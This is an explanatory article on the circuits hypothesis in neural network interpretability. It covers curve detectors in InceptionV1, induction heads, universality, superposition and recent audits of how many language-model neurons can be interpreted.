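# The circuits hypothesis: are neural networks made of understandable features and circuits?

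## What the hypothesis claims

The circuits hypothesis is that a trained neural network is made of parts people can understand. A network starts as a large collection of random numbers, and an automatic procedure adjusts them until the network does its job, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Nobody writes the resulting program, but Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that it consists of meaningful features, such as the presence of a curve or a wheel, and that the numbers joining these features form circuits, which work as understandable algorithms. The question is whether this is true, and for how much of a network.

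The circuits hypothesis is true of some parts of neural networks. Researchers have analysed individual circuits and found algorithms that they could write down and test. Single neurons in language models have mostly been hard to interpret, so researchers now look for understandable units in weighted combinations of neurons. The evidence on whole behaviours of language models is mixed. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tested six published circuits, and those from trained models met the criteria to varying degrees. No one has fully explained a large network, and in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class the field's core hypotheses as unproven.

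### Neurons, weights and directions

A neural network consists of neurons arranged in layers. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a number, called a weight, and adds up the products. In the image networks discussed here, it then replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Activity in an earlier neuron raises the later neuron's total if the weight between them is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

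The activations of one layer form a list of numbers, or vector. If a layer has two neurons with activations 3 and 1, its vector is (3, 1). A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. The direction (0.6, 0.8), applied to this layer, gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. The direction (1, 0) gives the first neuron alone, so a single neuron is the simplest case of a direction. Researchers often use ablation to find out what a component contributes, which means they switch it off and see what the network can no longer do.

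Most language models are transformers, which divide text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector, called the residual stream, at each position. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) neurons process each position separately. Both read from the residual stream and add their output back into it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token's vector and everything earlier components have added.

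### Three claims, offered as speculation

Olah and colleagues, all then at the AI company OpenAI, made three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features into circuits.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. This is universality.

The hypothesis also claims that people can rigorously study and understand both features and circuits, and this is its most substantive part. Any network has directions and weights by construction, but it is a discovery if the directions stand for properties a person could name and the weights between them make sense once one knows the names.

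Olah and colleagues called the claims speculative and compared them to three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann held that the cell is the unit of structure in living things, that it is both a distinct entity and a building block, and that cells form much as crystals do. Biologists kept the first two claims and rejected the third. Olah and colleagues used the comparison to show that a strong claim can be worth stating even if it may turn out false. Researchers still use the biological analogy. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings, as aiming to be the biology of deep learning, and they want their own theory of training to be its physics.

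The evidence for the claims was uneven from the start. The team had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, which persuaded them that the typical neuron, or in some cases another direction, is understandable. They also reported neurons that respond to several unrelated things and called these a major challenge. For universality, they had only what they called anecdotal evidence. They had found curve detectors and one other simple feature in four image networks, and simple features of this kind in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects.

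A high correlation between neurons in two networks is not enough to establish universality, because the neurons may represent different things. A detector for fur and a detector for a dog's body, for example, will be active on many of the same photographs. For stronger evidence, Olah and colleagues wanted someone to match features across several layers of several networks and then show that the weights between those features follow the same pattern. Barez and colleagues now distinguish a weak version of universality, in which networks converge on similar algorithms, from a strong version, in which their internal representations converge. They find that recurring features and circuits support the weak version, but that the evidence for the strong version is fragile. If universality failed altogether, researchers could still study circuits, but they would have to start again with each network.

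### What a circuit is

In the 2020 sense, a circuit is a part of a neural network made up of closely linked features and the weighted edges between them. Each feature is a neuron or a direction, and edges join features in adjacent layers. Most of the circuits Olah and colleagues studied had fewer than a dozen features.

If both nodes are neurons, the weight of the edge is simply the weight between them. If they are directions, written n₁ in the earlier layer and n₂ in the later one, the weight is n₁·W·n₂ᵀ, where W is the table of all weights between the two layers. (The raised T means only that n₂ stands as a column, so that the multiplication works.) Suppose each layer has two neurons and

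W = [[2, 0], [0, −1]], n₁ = (0.6, 0.8), n₂ = (0.8, 0.6).

Multiplying n₁ by W gives (1.2, −0.8). Multiplying that by n₂ gives 1.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 − 0.48 = 0.48. The first neuron of each layer, meanwhile, is joined to its counterpart by a weight of 2. The same wiring therefore looks different depending on which directions one takes to be the features: a strong link between two neurons, or a weak link between two combinations of them. (The 0.48 describes the link before the later layer turns negative totals into zero.)

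Image networks apply the same neuron at every place in the picture, so each edge between two neurons carries a small grid of weights, one for each relative position, instead of a single number. This makes the weights easier to read, because one can look at the grid as a picture.

Olah and colleagues also proposed a test: someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited. In the example, lowering the weight of 2 to 1 reduces the edge between n₁ and n₂ to exactly 0, although the two first neurons remain connected. A computer could make that prediction by arithmetic for any network, understandable or not. The test is meaningful when the prediction comes from a description in words. The team described one neuron as a car detector that responds to windows above wheels. If that description is right, one can predict before running the network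 that flipping the neuron's grids of weights upside down should produce a detector for overturned cars.

### Three readings

People who argue about the circuits hypothesis often defend or attack different things. At least three readings are in play:

1. *Some circuits are readable.* There are parts of trained networks whose weights a person can understand as an algorithm.
2. *The typical unit is readable.* Most neurons, or most of the directions a network uses, stand for something a person can describe.
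3. *Whole behaviours are explicable.* Readable circuits can account for what a network does on a task, and not only for how one small part of it works.

The claim that some circuits are readable needs only a few good examples, so it is the easiest to establish and the hardest to refute. It would be in doubt if researchers edited the weights of the best-understood circuits and the results repeatedly contradicted the descriptions of those circuits.

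Testing whether the typical unit is readable requires a random sample, because researchers choose the examples they present. Researchers could draw neurons at random, describe each from part of the data, and check the descriptions against new data and against edits to the weights. If most of the descriptions failed, the claim would be false of neurons, but it might still be true of directions. That is harder to test, because even a layer of two neurons has infinitely many directions, so a failed search never proves that there are no readable ones. The claim is testable only with a method that picks out the directions before anyone interprets them. Barez and colleagues also raise the possibility that a network may use coherent, reusable units of information for which people have no words, in which case it would be made of features that people can't understand.

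Olah and colleagues were hopeful that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a model's whole behaviours down into statements about its circuits. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* makes this more exact with three criteria: how far the circuit preserves the behaviour, how far the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is free of superfluous parts. It would count against a proposed explanation if the behaviour vanished when researchers ablated everything outside the circuit, survived when they ablated the circuit itself, or responded to weight edits in ways they had not predicted.

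An early reader of *Zoom In* worried that researchers might find plausible explanations for 95 per cent of a network's weights but miss something important in the other 5 per cent. One reply was to rebuild the network using only the part they understood and measure how much worse it performs. This is a fair test of understanding, but even if performance drops only slightly on average, the omitted part could still produce a rare and important behaviour.

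The first reading doesn't guarantee the second, because the clear examples may come from an unrepresentative part of a network. The second also doesn't guarantee the third, because a person may be able to understand each of a million parts and still have no explanation of the whole that they could follow.

### The doubts of 2020

When *Zoom In* appeared, researchers disagreed about whether neural networks contained meaningful features beyond the simplest ones. Part of the disagreement was about whether image networks mostly match textures. In an influential 2018 experiment, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and found that networks tended to classify them by texture, while people tended to classify them by shape. If networks mostly match textures, a supposed dog-head detector may only be detecting fur.

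Later work has weakened this doubt. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, pointed out that the hybrid pictures gave texture an advantage by spreading it over the background as well as the object. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. A standard image network kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when they smoothed texture away, but only 28 per cent when they destroyed local shape by cutting the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces. It kept 83 per cent with a coarser three-by-three shuffle, so these networks depend much more on local shape than on the overall arrangement. This is consistent with networks having detectors for wheels and snouts, but gives less support to the idea that they represent the whole car or dog.

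Other sceptics thought researchers were misreading neurons. A neuron can seem to track a property if the investigator looks only at the pictures that activate it most. Some papers had also argued that neurons with a clear meaning mattered less to the network than those without one. Olah and colleagues conceded that the field lacked the vocabulary to distinguish an object detector from a texture detector that correlates well with the object. They responded by testing each neuron in several independent ways, including by examining its weights.

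A third doubt came from the success of very deep residual networks, in which each layer adds a small correction to a running total. One reader thought this looked more like continuous adjustment of the data than a series of steps a person could follow. Olah and colleagues had already found curve detectors in a residual network, so understandable features can form in such networks. But curve detectors are simple features from early layers, and the objection is strongest for the deep layers.

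A trained network may not be readable, since many computations are not. SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data, for example, has no structure that would let anyone shortcut it. Defenders of the hypothesis argued that a network learns from a world full of recurring objects, such as trees and cars, and will probably take on some of that structure. This makes readable features plausible, but it does not show that the network stores them in a form people can find.

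### From images to text

*Zoom In* opened the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal Distill. The series was about InceptionV1, an image network with about 10,000 neurons, few enough that a group could try to understand each one and its connections. The thread invited short articles on single circuits or small families of features, and criticism from neighbouring fields. Its contributors organised the work in an open chat channel.

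Olah then moved to the AI company Anthropic, where the project turned to language models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) wrote that the approach needed to be "significantly rethought" for these models, partly because their attention heads resemble nothing in the image networks. The weights of an image network fix how strongly one place in the picture affects another. An attention head instead uses its weights to calculate, for each text, which earlier positions to copy from.

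The residual stream also changed the wiring diagram. Every component adds to the same stream, so a component can pass information to any later layer, not just the next one. Elhage and colleagues calculated the strength of these long-distance links by multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of another. The additive design thus helped researchers read deep networks, although it had first looked like an obstacle. However, one could rotate all the coordinates of the stream and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. The individual coordinates therefore have no special meaning, and researchers have to look for features as directions in the stream.

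The larger setback was that Elhage and colleagues had much less success with MLP neurons, the nearest equivalent of the neurons in InceptionV1. They began with toy models that had no MLP layers and at most two layers of attention, whereas the language model GPT-3 already had 96 layers. In the toy models they found induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed last time. But MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so the method did not cover most of the network. Anthropic's thread continues, and its *Circuits Updates* of June 2026 included new experiments with sparse autoencoders, a tool for extracting candidate features from a model's activations.

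The word "circuit" acquired a looser meaning with the change of subject. Barez and colleagues allow its nodes to be whole attention heads or MLP layers as well as features, and describe two lines of work. One looks for the smallest set of components that reproduces a behaviour over a collection of prompts. The other traces how features lead to the output on a single prompt, as attribution graphs do. In both, researchers start from a behaviour of the model and search for the parts responsible, whereas the Distill researchers started from parts and studied what they computed. A circuit in this looser sense can pass its tests even if nobody can say what some of its components do, so finding one does not by itself show that the network is understandable.

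## Single circuits taken apart by hand

The best evidence for readable circuits comes from two cases: a group of neurons that detect curves in the image network InceptionV1, and a pair of attention heads that continues repeated text in language models. In both cases, researchers described an algorithm in words, found it in the weights and ran experiments that could have proved them wrong.

### How the curve circuit works

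The curve detectors are ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. They respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to one orientation. Olah and colleagues found that these neurons get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer.

A five-by-five grid of weights connects each simpler detector to each full one. If the two have the same orientation, the positive weights form the shape of the curve, with zeros and small negative weights around them. The full detector's total input therefore rises when small pieces of curve bending the right way lie along the arc. If the simpler detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative.

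Suppose the arc covers five places in the grid, with weights of 2 for the matching detector and −2 for the opposite one (the numbers are invented). A complete curve activates the matching detector at all five places. If each activation is 1, the total is 5 × 2 = 10. A fragment that covers only two places gives 4. A curve that bends the other way gives −10, which the network replaces with zero.

The other detectors in the family have the same pattern of weights, turned to their own orientations, so someone who understands one of the ten largely understands the rest. This account is incomplete because the grids combine two steps of the network's arithmetic and ignore the point in between where negative values become zero. The team also did not know the role of many smaller weights.

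### Do the neurons really detect curves?

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that they do. Four come from what makes the neurons active:

- When a program adjusts an image to activate one of the neurons as strongly as possible, the result is a picture of curves.
- The photographs that activate the neuron most contain curves at the expected orientation.
- Drawn curves activate it too, while straight lines and sharp corners do not do so strongly.
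- When someone rotates a photograph, one detector gradually falls silent and the next becomes active.

The other three pieces of evidence come from the weights. First, the weights into the neurons form a sensible way of detecting curves. Second, the later neurons that use their output respond to things that contain curves, such as circles and spirals. Third, a person who understands the circuit can write new weights from scratch that do much the same job. Only these three bear on the claim about circuits, because a neuron could respond to curves without anyone being able to tell how.

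In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) gave quantitative evidence for the first group of arguments. They concentrated on one neuron, which was active in only 11 per cent of cases. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves with the wrong orientation and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. When the neuron was strongly active, the image reliably contained a curve.

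Strong activations are rare, though, and the weak ones are harder to explain. The team multiplied each level of activation by how often it occurs to measure its contribution to the neuron's average output. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of that output, and the team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise. Cammarata had looked at so many curves that afterimages made faint ones hard to judge. When the team visualised which earlier neurons had contributed, they found subtle curves in many of the images without a curve label. Their explanation is plausible, but the visualisations rely on the earlier neurons' preferred images, so they are not a fully independent check.

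Drawn curves allowed cleaner tests. The most effective ones raised a neuron's activation 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, and colour and brightness made little difference. But barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations. "Detects curves at this angle" therefore describes the neuron's general behaviour well but predicts its response to a particular picture less reliably.

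### Setting the weights by hand

In the most demanding test, Olah rebuilt the curve-detecting circuit with weights chosen by hand, and Cammarata extended it. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, reported in the Alignment Newsletter that there were around 50,000 weights and that they were set without looking at the original network. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues compared the hand-made neurons with the trained ones on drawn curves and found similar activations across a range of radii and orientations.

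Rebuilding a working circuit from the description is better evidence than a plausible reading of existing weights, because people can easily invent explanations for numbers they have already seen. If the description had left out an essential step, the rebuilt circuit would not have worked. Different weights can produce similar behaviour, so a working copy does not prove that the original works the same way. However, the team had also found the pattern in the trained weights.

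According to Shah, the copy could not handle variations in colour and texture the way the trained network could. The description therefore captured the geometry of curve detection but missed some of what makes the trained neurons work on ordinary photographs.

The family of curve detectors also turned out to be incomplete. Olah and colleagues had written that the detectors together cover all orientations, but the measurements in *Curve Detectors* showed gaps. These are partly filled by "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two quite different orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied a sparse autoencoder to the same network and found directions that respond to curves at several of the missing orientations. The autoencoder split one double-curve neuron mainly into two single-curve features and a remaining double-curve feature, which shrank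 as Gorton pushed the autoencoder to use fewer features at once. Gorton called this a very early report and supported it with examples, not a systematic count. Still, it suggests that some of the network's curve detectors can't be found by looking only at individual neurons, even in the family that researchers had studied most.

### How induction heads work

An induction head completes the pattern A B … A with B. If a text has mentioned "Rosa Ortiz" and "Rosa" appears again, the head makes "Ortiz" a more likely next word.

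The circuit needs two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies each token's identity to the position after it, so the position of "Ortiz" carries a mark meaning "preceded by Rosa". When the model reaches the second "Rosa", the later head compares that word with the marks at all earlier positions. The mark at "Ortiz" matches, so the head copies "Ortiz" forward, which raises its score as the next token.

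A head makes this comparison by multiplying two vectors, a query from the current position and a key from each earlier one. Take the text "Rosa Ortiz wrote Rosa", and let Rosa be (1, 0, 0), Ortiz (0, 1, 0) and wrote (0, 0, 1). The keys hold each position's predecessor:

| Position | Token | Key (the token before) | Match with the query (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rosa | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | Ortiz | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
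| 3 | wrote | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |

The head therefore attends to position 2 and copies the token there. A standard one-layer model cannot do this, because the marks must be in the residual stream before the second head reads them. The rule works for any A and B, so it works even on random sequences the model has never seen.

Elhage and colleagues had identified this mechanism from the weights of a two-layer model without MLP layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, asked whether it also explains in-context learning, a model's much broader ability to make better predictions as it gets more text. They measured in-context learning by comparing how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th.

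"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. It measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap grew abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and then stayed there. (A nat is a unit of prediction error on a logarithmic scale. A gap of 0.4 means the model gives the correct 500th token, on geometric average, about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th.) Induction heads formed during the same period. Neither change took place in one-layer models.

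To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning or merely appear at the same time, the team changed the design of some models so that each key could blend in the key of the token before. This lets a single layer form induction heads, which normally takes two. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. The team also ran more than 50,000 ablations of individual heads. In small models without MLP layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

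They had no such ablations for their full-scale models, and they rated their evidence accordingly. They called the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning strong and causal in small attention-only models, medium and causal in small models with MLP layers, and medium and correlational in large models. They also noted that the abrupt change might instead be the moment when a model learns to combine layers at all, in which case other mechanisms that depend on this would appear alongside induction heads. Researchers have since frozen selected activations during training and broken the formation of induction heads down into three sub-circuits, as Sawant and Krejčí (2026) describe in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*.

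Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in their largest model that went beyond literal copying. One matched words across English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. These heads also copied random sequences, so they met the team's definition of an induction head. For large models, that definition was based on behaviour, because the team could not trace the mechanism through MLP layers.

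### Other heads matter more in larger models

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ran the missing kind of test on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used a different measure, few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives ten worked examples of a task, such as translating a word, and the model has to complete an eleventh.

They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples illustrate. To find the function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the examples no longer illustrated the task, then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts. The more this raised the probability of the correct answer, the higher the head's score.

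Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct, but their scores are correlated, so removing the top induction heads also removes some heads that act as both. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy in models above a billion parameters fell about as much as when they removed heads at random. When they removed function-vector heads but spared the top induction heads, accuracy still fell substantially.

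The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues. On the older measure, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. Olsson and colleagues knew that the two measures were different and chose the more general one because they believed it correlates with few-shot learning on average. The newer experiments suggest that one measure can't substitute for the other.

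People were wrong to extrapolate from a circuit they understood to a broad ability they hoped it would explain, but none of this casts doubt on the two-step algorithm itself. Induction heads may still play a part in how the ability develops. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, and never saw the reverse. They speculate that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one.

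### Do the same circuits form in other networks?

The anecdotal evidence of 2020 came from curve detectors and one other simple feature, high-low frequency detectors. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side and smooth, blurry areas on the other, and seem to help the network find the edges of objects against an out-of-focus background. Olah and colleagues had not shown that the circuits behind either feature matched across networks. They planned an article comparing curve detectors across models, but the Distill thread does not list one.

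There are also hints from biology. Curve detectors in many models have a secondary preference for short lines at right angles to the curve. *Curve Detectors* reports that when researchers searched for the image that best activated a neuron in a macaque's visual cortex, they found a circle with lines sticking out of it, and calls this weak evidence. A feature discovered first in an artificial network and then found in a brain would be better evidence, and some neuroscientists suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

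Gurnee and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five language models that differed in their random starting weights. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had counterparts in the other models that were consistently active on the same text, although most of those neurons had a clear interpretation. So few matches count against universality at the level of neurons, but the models could still share directions.

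Induction heads recur much more widely, at least when identified by their behaviour. Olsson and colleagues found them in every model they studied that had more than one layer. They also saw signs that GPT-2 can produce the same behaviour through another mechanism, in which the earlier head finds the previous "Rosa" and copies its position in the text, and the later head moves that position one step forward and attends to the token there. A test based only on behaviour would not distinguish the two mechanisms.

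Networks trained on the same task may learn different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. Small changes to a network's settings or starting weights could change which of two methods it learned. The researchers could understand both methods, so a circuit can be understandable even if it doesn't appear in every network that learns the task.

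*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) found a similar split between two families of language models. Earlier researchers had reported that GPT-2 models share one circuit for working out which of two people a sentence refers to, and that Pythia models share a different one. Sun and Toneva made variants of each model by altering only components outside its circuit. They checked whether a variant's internal representations were closer to those of its original or to those of another model. The score is 1 if the comparison goes either way equally often, and 0 if the variant is always closer to its original. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but only 0.13 between them. The test assumes that the circuits were identified correctly. Two of the Pythia models were also unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.

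Circuits often carry over between models of the same family, but much less reliably between families. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Sawant and Krejčí write that without universality, efforts to understand language models would be practically doomed, because each network could have its own procedure for every task. Olah and colleagues thought researchers could still focus on a few important models and hope that these "stop changing every year".

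### Hand-picked cases

Curve detectors make up about a thousandth of InceptionV1's neurons. Researchers chose to study them partly because curves are easy to draw and the neurons are only a few layers from the input. Induction heads were found in toy models with no MLP layers, which had few other parts to misinterpret. Such cases can show that readable circuits exist, but not how common they are.

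The examples included high-low frequency detectors, which nobody on the team had predicted. All seven kinds of argument also apply to them with some adjustment. Olah and colleagues also went beyond the early layers, describing a circuit across four layers that handles left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways. The pathways inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. But the team had not yet tested this account by editing the weights, and some of their other checks take much more effort for complex features like these.

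Even simple circuits take a lot of work to analyze. The team expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. They thought researchers could usually grasp a neuron family's main function at a glance, which would make it feasible to survey a whole network, though with much weaker evidence for each neuron.

The curve circuit could also be described unusually briefly, because its parts are rotated copies of one another. Shah estimated in the Alignment Newsletter that this symmetry cut the amount a person has to understand by a factor of about 50. Shah did not know what the equivalent would be in language, or whether this kind of reduction is specific to vision.

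## Superposition and whether single neurons can be read

One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic because they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. They did not think this one was detecting a subtle property that cats and cars share, because images optimised to activate it showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

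Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to read. If two connected neurons each have one meaning, the weight between them stands for one relation, such as "wheels count towards cars". If each has five meanings, the same weight stands for 5 × 5 = 25 relations, and nobody can tell from its value which of them matter.

Olah and colleagues also proposed an explanation for polysemantic neurons. They had found a car detector that fed into neurons in the next layer that otherwise responded to dogs. They concluded that the network had spread the car feature over the dog neurons to save space, and called this superposition.

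### How a layer can store more features than it has neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked out when this kind of packing would pay. They trained very small networks on invented data. Each input x is a list of features, and each feature is usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze x into a shorter list, Wx, and then rebuild the original from it:

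x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the table W is one feature's direction in the smaller space. Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes x′ as close to x as possible, giving more weight to more important features.

Suppose there are three features and only two dimensions. The network can place the three directions at 120° to one another, like the spokes of a wheel. Each entry of WᵀW is the overlap between two directions, which is 1 for a direction with itself and −0.5 for any two different ones. With b = 0, the results are as follows:

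| Active features | x | WᵀWx | x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only one feature is active, the model recovers it perfectly, because the interference with the other two is negative and ReLU sets it to zero. When two are active, the model recovers each at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out.

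Packing three features into two dimensions therefore causes little error when the features rarely occur together. If each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others and always with a value of 1, the average squared error is about 0.004. Giving two features a dimension each and ignoring the third produces an error of 0.05, about 13 times as much. If each feature is active half the time, packing is slightly worse, with an error of 0.56 compared with 0.5 for ignoring the third feature.

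When features were active all the time, the trained networks stored only as many as they had dimensions. As features became rarer, the networks stored extra ones, first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and later in triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. The switch from leaving a feature out to storing it as an extra was abrupt. Without the ReLU, storing extra features never helped, because nothing removed the interference between them.

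Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can happen and gave conditions for it. But they built those conditions into the data and wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

If it does carry over, the first claim of the circuits hypothesis can still hold, because *Zoom In* defined features as directions. But researchers would have to find the right directions and read those instead of neurons. This argument led much of the field to sparse autoencoders. Some evidence from image networks also supported reading directions rather than neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet, an early image network, with its principal components, the directions in which a layer's activity varies most. The principal components gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand.

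However, polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* uses "superposition" only for cases where a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer with two neurons could store two features as (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

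### The car circuit, read again

In October 2026 Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, took back its main example. Cammarata's paper *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the car circuit never showed superposition. If the network had stored the car feature among the dog neurons, a later neuron should retrieve it by adding up the neurons that carry the car signal and cancelling out the dog signal. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, says nothing in the network reads that combination. Cammarata also never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no published example.

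This is a good objection because a feature that no later neuron can use is not stored in any useful sense. It removes the best-known example of superposition in a real network, but does not affect the toy model's arithmetic.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars. The team had ruled out this kind of shared property in 2020. The methods researchers used on curve detectors could settle the question. If the new reading is right, a simple drawing of a V should activate the neuron, even with no other cat or car features.

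The team originally found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, which Cammarata attributes to the network's architecture and weak tools. After later improvements to the architecture, with no change to the network's size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. These improvements should not have helped so much if the network had been packing features together because it had too few neurons. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. The curve features that Gorton found only as directions fit Cammarata's explanation less well, because they suggest that even an early layer of the original network doesn't give every feature its own neuron.

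### From 1.7 per cent to 90 per cent

Early studies of neurons in language models had been discouraging. In 2023 OpenAI ran an automated project, which Cammarata had started, to explain the neurons of a language model. About 1.7 per cent of them counted as interpretable on the project's most generous measure. That year Anthropic also studied a small one-layer model. The rater in that study gave the median neuron 0 points out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

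Neurons in many recent language models multiply two numbers, so their activations can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Each sign of a neuron's activation is called a pole. Cammarata now estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

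It would be a mistake to read these figures as a rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent on one scale. The models are different, the tools are better, and the audits asked different questions. Several choices raise or lower the result:

- *How weak an activation counts.* One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic. At weaker levels it also responds to other voyages and to steam engines. An auditor who looks only at strong activations will find one job, while one who includes the weak ones will find a looser group of topics. For strong activations alone, Cammarata puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97 per cent, from fairly small samples.
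- *What the auditor looks at.* Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". The tool had missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.
- *What counts as one job.* Cammarata watched a neuron that detected "iy" during training come to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might list unrelated meanings, while someone who knew its history might see one meaning that had grown. Closely related idioms in two languages could likewise count as one job or two.
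- *Whether to count poles or neurons.* A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative contributes two clean poles to the total. This can be defended, since the two signs push the model's output in opposite directions, but it gives a higher figure than a count of neurons with a single job.

Cammarata acknowledges that the number depends on such choices and included it because early readers wanted at least a rough one. The way "iy" grew into "do it yourself" also shows why the choices matter. If most mixtures form this way, a person can often work out why the meanings belong together, but under superposition the only reason may be that the features rarely occur at the same time.

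An auditor may also find meaning where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several common methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. The title refers to a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. An estimate that neurons have "one main job" is therefore more convincing if the descriptions of those jobs also predict something.

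### Testing the descriptions

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide such tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. The paper also comes from Goodfire, and Cammarata is a co-author. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

To find out how many neurons matter at any one time, they first kept only the most active neurons in the chosen experts for each token and set the weakest 92.2 per cent to zero. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most of a neuron's influence thus comes from its strong activations, which are also the easiest for people to describe, so an auditor has some justification for ignoring the weak ones.

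They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. A second model, given only a neuron's description, could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because a model given the description "Colorado" can tell passages about Colorado from random ones even if the neuron responds to western states in general, or to only some mentions of Colorado.

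In a harder test, they ablated a neuron, then replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted token by token from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired in this way. The descriptions therefore capture most, but not all, of what a neuron contributes when it is strongly active. The agents could also write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

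Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's activations by the parts of the model that cause them and the parts that use them. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but they report that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

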